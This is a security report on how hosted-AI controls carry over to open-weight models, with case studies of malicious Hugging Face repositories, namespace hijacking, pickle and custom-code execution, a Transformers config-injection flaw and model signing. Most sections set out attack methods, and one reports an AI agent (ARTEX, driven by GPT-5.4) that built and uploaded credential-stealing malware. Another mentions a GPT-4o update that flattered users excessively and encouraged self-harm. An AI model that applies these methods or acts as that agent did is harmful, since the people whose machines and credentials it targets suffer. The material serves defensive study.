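# Application security controls for open-source AI models built and run by many parties

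## Controls run by one provider, and who holds them when a model is open

Application security is the practice of protecting a program itself from attack, rather than the network around it. It is part of software security, which IEEE's reference page *Software Security* describes as the design, testing and maintenance work that keeps intruders out, data private and services running. According to IEEE's *Application Security*, typical tasks include reviewing code, scanning running systems for weaknesses and keeping out libraries with known flaws. A security control is a single measure of this kind, such as a password check or a log.

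AI applications have all of these concerns and add a component that nobody wrote line by line. A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. A flaw can be in those numbers, in the program that loads them, or in what the surrounding application allows the model to do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives an example of the last kind, in which text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous when the model can write to a database.

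Some companies offer their models only through their own online service. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.AI are open in this sense. Most familiar controls developed around online services, where one company holds every part of the system. When a model is open, different organizations hold those parts, and they may never have dealt with one another.

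### One request through a hosted service

Suppose an accountant at a small firm pastes a supplier's contract into a hosted AI service and asks for the payment terms. The provider's engineers have already applied several controls: they built the serving program from libraries they had checked, scanned the files for malicious code and limited who could alter the stored weights. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends that developers also record provenance, meaning evidence of where each dataset, framework and pretrained model came from. If somebody later finds a vulnerability in a training framework, the provider can look up which of its models it trained with that framework.

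The provider also tested how well the model does its job and how it responds to hostile or dangerous requests before releasing it. Google suggests recording such results in a signed attestation, a statement with a cryptographic signature that another party can verify.

When the accountant's request arrives, the login ties it to an account that the provider can close. A rate limit caps how many requests that account may send in a given time. This protects capacity and slows down what Natanzi and Tang call the adaptive query adversary, an attacker who sends many queries and uses each response to improve the next query. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across requests and accounts, since each message in a campaign can look innocent on its own.

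An input filter then checks the request. It is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text as allowed or forbidden, and is often itself a small model. The main model, which the provider has trained to refuse some requests, writes an answer, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI layers trained refusals and classifiers in this way. According to the article, traditional classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy usually means retraining them.

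The service logs the exchange. If something goes wrong, an incident response team reads the logs, closes accounts, replaces stolen credentials and tells the people affected. Engineers patch the software or swap the model, and every customer gets the repaired version from the next request on. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's open release of gpt-oss-120b, which the company had no comparable way to take back. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

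These controls do not make a hosted service reliably safe. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends combining safeguards because single ones fail, and it reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. Fine-tuning by customers can also override a hosted model's guardrails, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Open models are therefore fairly compared with hosted services whose layered safeguards sometimes fail, but whose providers can notice the failures and respond.

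### What an open release contains

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its training data and training code may be unavailable. The Open Source Initiative sets a stricter standard for open-source AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make modification practical, they must also receive the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the training data. Data that its owner cannot share may stay private, but the information about it must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

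The difference matters for security because a reviewer with only the weights can observe what a model does but can do little to check how it came to do it. Much of what people call open-source AI gives reviewers only the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site that stores and distributes models and datasets). The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

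A downloaded model is a folder of files, here called the model artifact. The files differ in what they can do to the computer that opens them.

The weights are numbers and take up nearly all the space. Some releases add an adapter, a small extra set of weights that changes a larger model's behavior. Separate configuration files give the number and size of the model's layers, and tokenizer files give the vocabulary the software uses to cut text into pieces and assign each piece a number. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model takes as input. If a model has an unusual design, its publisher may also include Python code, which some serving software runs while loading the model.

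These categories overlap. A configuration file can direct the loader to a Python file, and files in some older weight formats can run code when a user opens them. Approving a model by name is therefore too imprecise, and *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI*, a newsletter article, argues that a security team should instead trust the exact revision of every component and the software that interprets those components.

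### From the developer to the deployer

Now suppose the accountant's firm decides that contracts should not leave its machines. It looks for an open model that handles legal text and fits on its one server.

The original developer trained a general model and uploaded it to a hub. A second party, the fine-tuner, trained it further on contracts and uploaded the result. The new version is a derivative, a model made from another by fine-tuning, adding an adapter, merging several models or quantizing.

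A third party then quantizes the model, storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, it needs about 35. In a simple version of the method, the converter divides the weights into small groups, picks a scale *s* for each group, and replaces every weight *w* with the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*). Each *q* is one of only sixteen values, so it fits in 4 bits. The serving software later rebuilds an approximate weight as *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 is stored as 5 and rebuilt as 0.5.

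The conversion usually makes the model slightly less accurate. It also affects security evidence, an effect that is easy to overlook. Nearly every number in the file changes, so a checksum or signature on the original weights does not match the converted ones. Test results for the original model may well still hold for the converted one, but somebody has to confirm that they do.

The firm downloads the quantized version from the hub and loads it with serving software, which reads the artifact and answers requests. A separate group of programmers maintains that software. The firm is the deployer, the party that runs the model in its own systems.

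Such chains are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, with base models at the root and derivatives as branches. Longpre and colleagues found that quantization had grown fivefold and that a new layer of intermediaries was repackaging other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from lmstudio-community, a repackager, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek's at 9.6%. Many users of a well-known model have therefore never downloaded a file from the company that trained it.

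Hugging Face was itself a deployer at the end of such a chain in July 2026, when it investigated a break-in using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had developed. It ran a quantized build under NVIDIA's account, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The table lists the controls from the accountant's hosted request and shows who holds each one when the model is open. The last column lists what the hosted provider could do for all its users but no party can do for an open model.

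| Control | Who holds it for an open model | What nobody holds |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | The deployer, for its own users | The power to cut off someone who has a copy |
| Rate limits and abuse monitoring | The deployer, on its own traffic | A view of misuse across all installations |
| Input and output filters | The deployer, sometimes with a filter model from the developer | The power to keep filters switched on elsewhere |
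| Secure build and file scanning | Each party for the files it makes; the hub for uploads; the deployer for downloads | One build process that covers the whole chain |
| Testing before release | The developer, fine-tuner and converter for their own versions; the deployer for the finished system | A test of every derivative before people use it |
| Patching and rollback | The developer, converter or software maintainers publish a fix; the deployer installs it | The power to update or withdraw every copy |
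| Logging | The deployer; the hub for downloads | A complete record of use |
| Incident response | Each party within its own systems | Authority over the other parties' response |

The deployer appears in every row, so the accountant's firm can still have most of the hosted service's protections if it builds them itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, released with the model in August 2025, warns developers and enterprises that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections of its hosted products. It also says that if attackers fine-tune the released model for harm, OpenAI can neither add further mitigations nor revoke access. According to OpenAI's help page, the company does not serve these models through its API or ChatGPT.

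Another company can also offer an open model as a hosted service. For its customers, that company is again a single provider, which can enforce a login and patch one installation. Its controls apply only to those customers, because anyone who dislikes them can download the weights instead.

That possibility also weakens some of the deployer's controls. An attacker looking for an input that misleads the firm's model can download the same model and experiment privately, with no rate limit and no log of the attempts. The attacker needs to send the firm only the finished attack. How well it works depends on the firm's own filters and the rest of its application, which the attacker cannot download from a hub.

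Filters and patches raise a different problem because they depend on other people choosing to use them. Casper and colleagues say filters are valuable to release alongside weights but trivial for a user to disable. Tse and colleagues add that filters still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse. The accountant's firm has good reason to leave its filter on, so the ease of disabling it matters less to the firm than to a regulator worried about criminals. Patch failures are harder to notice. Tse and colleagues observe that a hosted provider can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas an open-weight fix works only where downstream developers adopt it. Correcting a base model also doesn't fix a derivative until somebody repeats the fine-tuning and conversion.

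Long chains of participants make it harder to determine who is responsible for a fault. Casper and colleagues warn that one participant can introduce harmful behavior that all later parties inherit, and the participants often work in different jurisdictions.

### What openness adds to security

Open models also give defenders access that a hosted service cannot. Outside researchers can examine the weights and accompanying files, compare the developer's claims with the model's actual behavior, and attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use. Tse and colleagues list these benefits, though their framework is partly the work of Z.AI, which has an interest in the case for open models. They also admit that the benefits depend on people with the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Developers are disclosing less about their training data, which limits the benefits further.

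Running a model locally keeps data with its owner, which was the accountant's reason for switching, and removes the dependence on one supplier's rules. During the July 2026 investigation, Hugging Face first sent the attackers' commands to hosted models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, and that no attacker data or credentials left the company's environment. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it is not a neutral source, but any response team that has to feed real attack code to a model would face the same difficulty.

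A deployer with its own copy of a model can also keep using a version that works, because no supplier can retire that copy or change its behavior. For the same reason, OpenAI cannot take back the copies of gpt-oss-120b that others hold, even if the model proves dangerous.

### Three questions to put to each control

Existing frameworks for dividing responsibility for AI systems deal mainly with what each party should do. One of them, CoSAI's *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), distinguishes model providers, serving, platform providers and users. This report uses three questions of its own to assess what each party in the cases below is able to do.

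A control *transfers* if some party in the open ecosystem can run it with the same effect it has for a single provider. For example, the accountant's firm can require a login for its own server. That login protects the firm's data as well as a hosted login would, but it does nothing to exclude a known abuser from the model altogether.

A hub can stop new downloads from a model's page by taking the page down, but this doesn't affect copies already on other people's disks or derivatives under other names. This hardly matters for some controls, because a deployer applies them to its own copy every time it runs the model. Patches and recalls, however, work only if they reach the copies already made.

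Inside one company, an engineer who doubts a test result can ask the people who ran the test. The accountant's firm has only the evidence that came with the download, which can range from a signed attestation tied to the exact files to a sentence in a description that anyone could have written. Even basic facts may be missing, such as whether a model is quantized. Hugging Face offered no single official marker for this, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched model names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit", and had to exclude models whose names contained "unquantized".

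## A fake OpenAI release: verifying who published a model

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. Its Hugging Face address is openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). On May 7, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its model card, the description a publisher puts on a model's page, repeated OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation.

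HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the copy had different instructions. They told users to download the whole repository and run a start file on Windows, or a Python script called loader.py on other systems. The script first ran decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check on the files, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, a chain of further downloads ended in a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed and the script hid the error.

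Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, but this did not help anyone who had already run the script. HiddenLayer advised those users to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it.

Criminals also imitate hosted services with fake login pages. But a customer who has the provider's correct web address reaches the provider's model, because the browser checks that the site controls that address. On a model hub such as Hugging Face, every model is under the hub's own address, so the user has to work out who is behind the account.

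### Downloads, likes and account age

Before its removal, the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Its clearest evidence is the names of the 667 accounts that left the likes. Of these, 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 fit neither pattern. HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, so the number of real victims remains unknown.

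A download count records requests for files, which a script can make as easily as a person. Liking a model requires an account, but a script can create accounts too. Once the counts are high enough, the model appears on the trending list, where real users find a popular page with OpenAI's text on it.

Attackers have also done this on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that the security company JFrog found in late November 2026. The accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or roughly 200 per repository. On Hugging Face, 175 accounts hosted 3,501 pages. All the pages appeared on a single day, but most of the accounts had been created the previous year. An account's age is therefore not much better evidence that it can be trusted than its popularity.

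Even genuine counts would not show who published a model. They measure interest in a page, and a good copy of a page attracts the same interest as the original.

### Look-alike names

Typosquatting means registering a name that people will mistake for a familiar one. It has troubled software registries for years. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on a system for detecting such names, cites more than 250 fake packages published to exploit popular JavaScript ones. Names on Hugging Face have two parts, the account and the model, and an attacker can imitate either. The Privacy Filter attackers copied the model's name exactly. They could not register "openai", which OpenAI already held, so they chose an account name that resembled the name of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. An organization that has never opened an account has less protection, because attackers also register names that exactly match known organizations,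 as Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* warns.

Software registries can treat a slightly altered name as a warning sign. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) explains that this works less well for models because people routinely make small changes to model names, such as adding a suffix that may only indicate a different size or file format. The usual detectors will therefore catch some impostors and miss others. The paper identified no typosquatting incidents on Hugging Face.

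HiddenLayer's investigation found names of this kind. On April 24, two weeks before the Privacy Filter discovery, an account called anthfu had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader script. One was named Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF, which looks like an ordinary conversion of a Qwen model to anyone used to model hubs. The name starts with the model's family and version, then gives its size, and ends with GGUF, a file format for running models locally. Many legitimate repackagers use similar names.

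In a study presented at the Internetware conference in June 2025, researchers tried to measure how common impersonation is on Hugging Face. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and identified 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes. Of these, 10.4%, or about 164, had suspicious and harmful characteristics. Among 127,011 organization accounts, they found 302 with look-alike names, of which 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent. They also found 625 look-alikes among 219,812 datasets, and 42.2% of a sample of these showed signs of deliberate impersonation.

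About 164 models in a million is roughly one in 6,200, so a deployer who picked models at random would seldom come across a fake. But people choose models from search results and trending lists, where attackers try to place their fakes. The comparison covered only imitations of the 100 most downloaded models. A release as new as Privacy Filter was in May 2026 could easily be missing from that list and still attract a lot of attention.

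A fake model can become popular even when its account name doesn't imitate a real publisher's. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the company Pluto Security's findings on 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and targeted people who run models on their own graphics processors. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

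By October 28 that repository had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warned that downloads are not infections, and estimated that the attacker's main wallet had taken in only about $5,000. Taking the accounts down had limited effect, because 19 more repositories appeared within days. Anyone who looked at the account name could have seen that it was not Qwen's. The script ran only for users who had turned on a setting that lets a model's publisher, even a stranger, run Python code on the server.

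### Old names with new owners

A deployer can also choose the right publisher and later receive files from a different one. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an organization deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the organization's old name and recreate a model under it. Programs that still requested the original model would then receive the new publisher's files.

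Until somebody does this, requests for a deleted model fail, so its users have a chance to notice. Transfers are more dangerous. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing code keeps working. If the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and programs that use the old name keep working but with the attacker's files.

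Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face and put a green check mark beside those Google had verified as deployable. Some of these models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one such account and uploaded a model under the original name, containing code that opened a connection to their server. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained control of the environment running the model, a container with limited access to the rest of the platform. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint.

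Saraf and Balassiano removed their code afterward and reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. They do not report any criminal use of the method, but their demonstrations show that a cloud customer can run an impostor's model without visiting Hugging Face.

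### Pinning an exact revision

A simple defense against changed files is to request one exact version. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, the system programmers use to track changes to code. Git gives every saved state, called a revision or commit, an identifier calculated from its contents and history. A program that requests a model by name alone normally receives the latest revision. Saraf and Balassiano recommend including the identifier in the request, a practice known as pinning.

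If an attacker takes over the name, the new repository has no revision with the old identifier, so the download fails. Someone then has to investigate, but the substitute isn't loaded. The identifier has to be the full commit hash, since a label such as "main" points to the newest revision.

Pinning also protects against a publisher who changes a model after gaining users. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on two models from an account called Mir2k, each with a malicious Windows program hidden at the end of its file. On November 26 the publisher updated the chat template so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run that program. A user who had pinned an earlier revision would not have received the new template, but would still have had the hidden program, which was already in the earlier files.

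A pin shows that the files are the ones somebody chose earlier, but that choice may have been bad. It also covers only the files in the repository. In the Privacy Filter case, loader.py fetched its command from outside the repository each time it ran, so the attackers could change what it did without editing any files. Some configurations load Python code from a second repository, which needs its own pin.

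### Verified organizations

Organizations on Hugging Face can support their claims of identity by becoming verified, which requires showing that they control an associated web domain, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023). The paper put adoption at 3.19%. That figure is three years old, but it illustrates a problem with any optional mark, which is that users learn to ignore its absence when most honest publishers lack it.

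The mark connects an account to a domain, but the user still has to know that the domain is the right one. An attacker who owns a convincing look-alike domain controls it as fully as OpenAI controls its own. Domain control also doesn't guarantee that the right employee uploaded a particular file or that the account's password is safe.

A user can make a similar check without a badge by starting at the company's website and following its link to the hub, since only the company can put a link on its own site. A link from the model's page to the company doesn't show who published the model, because anyone can add one. The fake Privacy Filter page linked to a genuine OpenAI document.

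### How model signing works

A link or a badge identifies a page on a hub. Model signing attaches the evidence to the files themselves, so that it stays with them when they leave the hub. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a specification for it. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's signing tool calculates a hash of every file in the model folder. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
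2. The tool writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one.
4. A certificate binds the public key to an identity, such as a company's release account.
5. Before loading the model, the deployer's tool checks the certificate and the signature, hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest.

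The manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them go into a small separate file that accompanies the model, so signing doesn't change the weights.

An organization must guard a long-lived private key for years, and a thief can use it unnoticed. Sigstore, a free signing service that the specification supports, avoids the need for such keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this account to a new key and expires within minutes. The tool signs the manifest, discards the private key and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Years later, a verifier can use the log to confirm that the tool signed the manifest while the certificate was valid.

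This moves the risk to the publisher's login, because anyone who takes over that account can sign models as the publisher. The signature will still appear in the log, where the publisher can discover it if someone is monitoring the log.

### Two attacks on a signed model

Suppose the accountant's firm from the previous section wants a contract-reading model from Northfield, an invented legal software company. Northfield signs a manifest that lists a hash for each of the model's three files, shown in the middle column below. The firm's tool calculates the hashes in the right-hand column from the files it downloaded. The values are invented and cut to four characters; real ones usually have 64.

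| File | Hash in Northfield's manifest | Hash of the firm's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Configuration | b209 | e884 |
| Tokenizer | 53fa | 53fa |

The configuration file has changed since Northfield signed it, so the tool refuses to load the model. The attacker could also edit the manifest to read e884, but then Northfield's signature would no longer match the manifest, and the attacker cannot make a new signature without Northfield's key.

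An attacker might instead leave the three files unchanged and add a fourth, such as a loader script. All three hashes would still match, so the tool must also reject any file the manifest does not list.

Suppose an impostor opens an account called Northfield-AI and uploads the three files with the altered configuration. The impostor makes a new manifest that lists the configuration's hash as e884, and signs it through Sigstore with an account of their own. Every hash matches, the signature is valid and the certificate is genuine, so a tool that checks only for a valid signature will accept the model.

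The firm can stop this attack by telling the tool which identity to expect. The check then fails because the certificate lists the impostor's account, while the firm's policy requires Northfield's. But the firm must learn Northfield's signing identity from somewhere other than the download page, such as a contract or Northfield's own website. If it copies the identity from the model card, the impostor can list their own account there and the check will pass.

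The firm also has to use its own checking tool, because the function in loader.py that appeared to verify the files fetched the malware.

### Who signs and who checks

Signing transfers well to open models because a publisher can sign once, and any deployer can then check the signature without contacting the publisher or the hub. The check also works on copies already made, such as one on a colleague's disk or in an old backup, provided that the publisher signed that version.

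Signing covers a derivative only if the person who made it signs again, since Northfield's signature will not match a quantized copy. The converter can sign the new files and record the hashes of the originals, so the firm can see who did the conversion and which files that person claims to have started from. This does not show that the conversion was faithful. Repackagers account for a large share of downloads, so if only the original developers signed, many users would have nothing to check.

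NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalog in 2025, but advice to deployers still relies mostly on other measures. HiddenLayer's Privacy Filter advisory does not mention signatures. Saraf and Balassiano recommend three practical steps: pinning, keeping internal copies, and searching code for names an attacker could claim. Google's daily scan looks for missing account owners. Publishers have little reason to sign models if nobody checks the signatures, and deployers who refuse unsigned models today would have to give up many useful ones.

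### Signed models that do harm

A publisher can sign a harmful model as easily as a safe one. Mir2k could have validly signed both versions of its models, and the seven accounts in the Qwen2 campaign could have signed everything they uploaded. An attacker who loses one identity can create another.

This is correct, and it limits what a deployer should conclude from a signature. Signing addresses impersonation. The Privacy Filter attackers only had to impersonate OpenAI, without finding a flaw in its model or breaking into its account. A user who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have rejected their repository without having to recognize its script as malicious.

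A signed manifest also helps a deployer check whether a laboratory's test report applies to its own files, if the report includes the hashes of the files tested. A publisher who has signed those files cannot plausibly deny having released them. Finding harmful behavior in genuine weights still requires testing, and a signature from an unknown account is no reason to skip it.

### Allow-lists and internal copies

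An organization can turn these checks into a rule with an allow-list, a record of the models that its systems may load. Vertex AI's check marks worked much like an allow-list of names, and Saraf and Balassiano got their own model past them by taking over a name. An entry for the accountant's firm should therefore give the exact revision, the file hashes and the expected signer, if there is one. Noting who approved the model and on what evidence also helps, because a listing shows only that somebody approved it.

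Staff can bypass a list of approved models if no technical control enforces it. Saraf and Balassiano advise searching a company's code for references to models, including in default settings and comments, where reviewers seldom look. For sensitive systems, they recommend copying approved models to storage that the company controls and loading them only from there. A change of ownership on the hub then doesn't affect the company's servers, and the model remains available even if the publisher deletes it.

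An internal copy is only as safe as the original files. If the accountant's firm had copied Open-OSS/privacy-filter on May 7, employees would have kept getting loader.py from the firm's own storage after Hugging Face took the page down. Saraf and Balassiano therefore say a company should scan and verify a model before copying it.

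## Credential-stealing models: scanning files that can run code

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. It was named like a small, fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, but its files contained a program that steals passwords and keys. JFrog's researchers reported it the same day. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, an attack tool driven by a language model, in this case GPT-5.4. Two weeks earlier, Ofonagoro had reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026) that criminals were abusing ARTEX agents. Nobody has identified the person directing this agent.

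Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent loaded its own model as a test. The hidden program stole the OpenAI key, database password and task list from the agent's machine and sent them to Hugging Face, where they exposed the operation. The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. About five hours after the first upload, it published mistral-7b-utterance under a new account name. This model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it.

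Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reported back from a real victim. The attack is still worth studying because loading the model with an unsafe setting would have been enough to run the attacker's code, whereas people who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter had to start a script themselves.

### Pickle files and safetensors

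Pickle is Python's standard format for saving an object to a file. Complicated objects don't reduce easily to plain data, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them, which can include calling a named function with specified values. In a safe file, that function might assemble a block of numbers into one layer's weights. An attacker can substitute a function that runs a system command, and Python will run the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

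PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building and running models, has a mode called weights_only that limits this. It accepts tensors (blocks of numbers) and a few simple data types, and refuses to import anything else. The mode has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. ThreatRoundup reports that the default setting blocks the two malicious pickles in the fake Llama model. A user who has an older version, or who turns the setting off to load a file it rejects, doesn't have that protection.

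The safetensors format leaves out the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers. If the header lists a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each, the tensor must take up 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes. The loader can check that the listed start and end positions are that far apart, then copy the bytes into memory. It never calls a function that the file's author chose. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, but a program that copies numbers is much easier to write correctly than one that follows instructions from an unknown author.

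Safetensors therefore blocks only attacks that use pickle files. A model also needs code that describes how its layers fit together, and a safetensors file doesn't contain that code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) argues that weights-only formats shift the problem of trust to whoever supplies the code. For common designs this is the maintainer of the loading library, but for unusual ones it is often the model's publisher. The fake Llama model's configuration pointed the loader to the attacker's Python files, which would run before the loader read any weights. Converting the model's pickles to safetensors would not have protected a user who permitted custom code.

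### Custom code that the user permits

That permission is a setting called trust_remote_code in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. When the setting is on, the library downloads the Python files listed in a model's configuration and runs them with all the permissions of the user loading the model. The Qwen2 mining campaign depended on the same setting.

The setting exists for good reasons. A researcher who invents a new way for a model to keep track of word order has to supply the code, because no library includes it yet. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a well-known model that people load with the setting on.

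One study measured how common custom code is in model repositories by collecting the file lists of every model on five platforms. It counted a repository as having custom code if the publisher had tagged it that way or if it contained Python files with the names that loaders look for. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) met this definition. The share was between 3% and 5% on the Chinese platforms OpenCSG and ModelScope, and all 42 repositories on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab had custom code. The total across the five platforms was around 45,000. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

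Siddiq and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in this code. They narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading and ran several analysis tools on those. Semgrep flagged 4.60% of the Hugging Face repositories, most often for unsafe use of pickle and similar formats. Bandit flagged 7.70%, but 78% of its findings concerned a harmless-looking Python statement that programmers use to check their assumptions. YARA, which matches files against patterns taken from known malware, flagged 6.98%, but more than four fifths of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. These figures mostly reflect careless programming and false alarms, and do not show that thousands of publishers are attackers.

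The researchers also ran four other scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses, and these found nothing in the code that runs during loading. According to the researchers, these tools concentrate on the saved model and mostly ignore the Python code around it. A pickle scanner therefore has nothing to examine in a model like the fake Mistral one, which has no weights and does all its damage in Python.

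In more than 600 developer discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found users who mistakenly thought the setting only allowed the library to read a model's metadata, and others who confused it with pinning a revision. The setting is best used with a pin, which keeps the publisher from replacing Python files that the deployer has already read.

### Flaws in the loading library

For about six months, refusing pickles and leaving trust_remote_code off was not enough to protect some users of Transformers. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) is the official record of the flaw, which is numbered CVE-2026-4372 in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. An attacker could put the address of a second repository into a field of a model's configuration file that was meant for internal use. The library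 failed to filter out that field, so when a user loaded the model with the ordinary command, it downloaded and ran code from the second repository. It did this without warning, even if the user had explicitly set trust_remote_code to false.

The sources disagree about which versions are affected. The MITRE record lists every version before 5.3.0. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, by Pluto Security, the company that disclosed the flaw, gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also have the optional kernels package. Pluto's range is more convincing because the company traces the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025. In either case, upgrading to version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, fixes the problem.

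The record's text describes the flaw as critical, but the flaw's score is 7.8 out of 10, which the scoring system ranks as high rather than critical. The score is lower partly because the attack works only if a user loads the malicious model. As of May 26, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed no exploitation of the flaw.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Pluto's estimate that the vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times. Far fewer computers were exposed, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and many machines never had the kernels package. However, TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* describes the package as common on systems with graphics processors, the machines most likely to run large models.

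Digregorio and colleagues found similar flaws in two other libraries, Keras and Skops, which both advertise a safer way of loading complete models. Keras is widely used for neural networks, and Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 for models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format that can't run anything by itself. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, and each let a malicious model run any code the attacker chose.

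The Keras flaws show why these problems are hard to fix for good. Keras has a "safe mode" that is on by default, but in vulnerable versions a configuration file could still list an ordinary Python function as a model layer, and Keras would call it during loading. The maintainers then restricted models to functions from trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. The researchers next found Keras functions that a model could use to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when loading files in an older format.

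Google's security team said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and summed up its view as "models are code." The Keras maintainers fixed the flaw in the older format anyway. Fixes only help people who install them, and the paper found that Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones.

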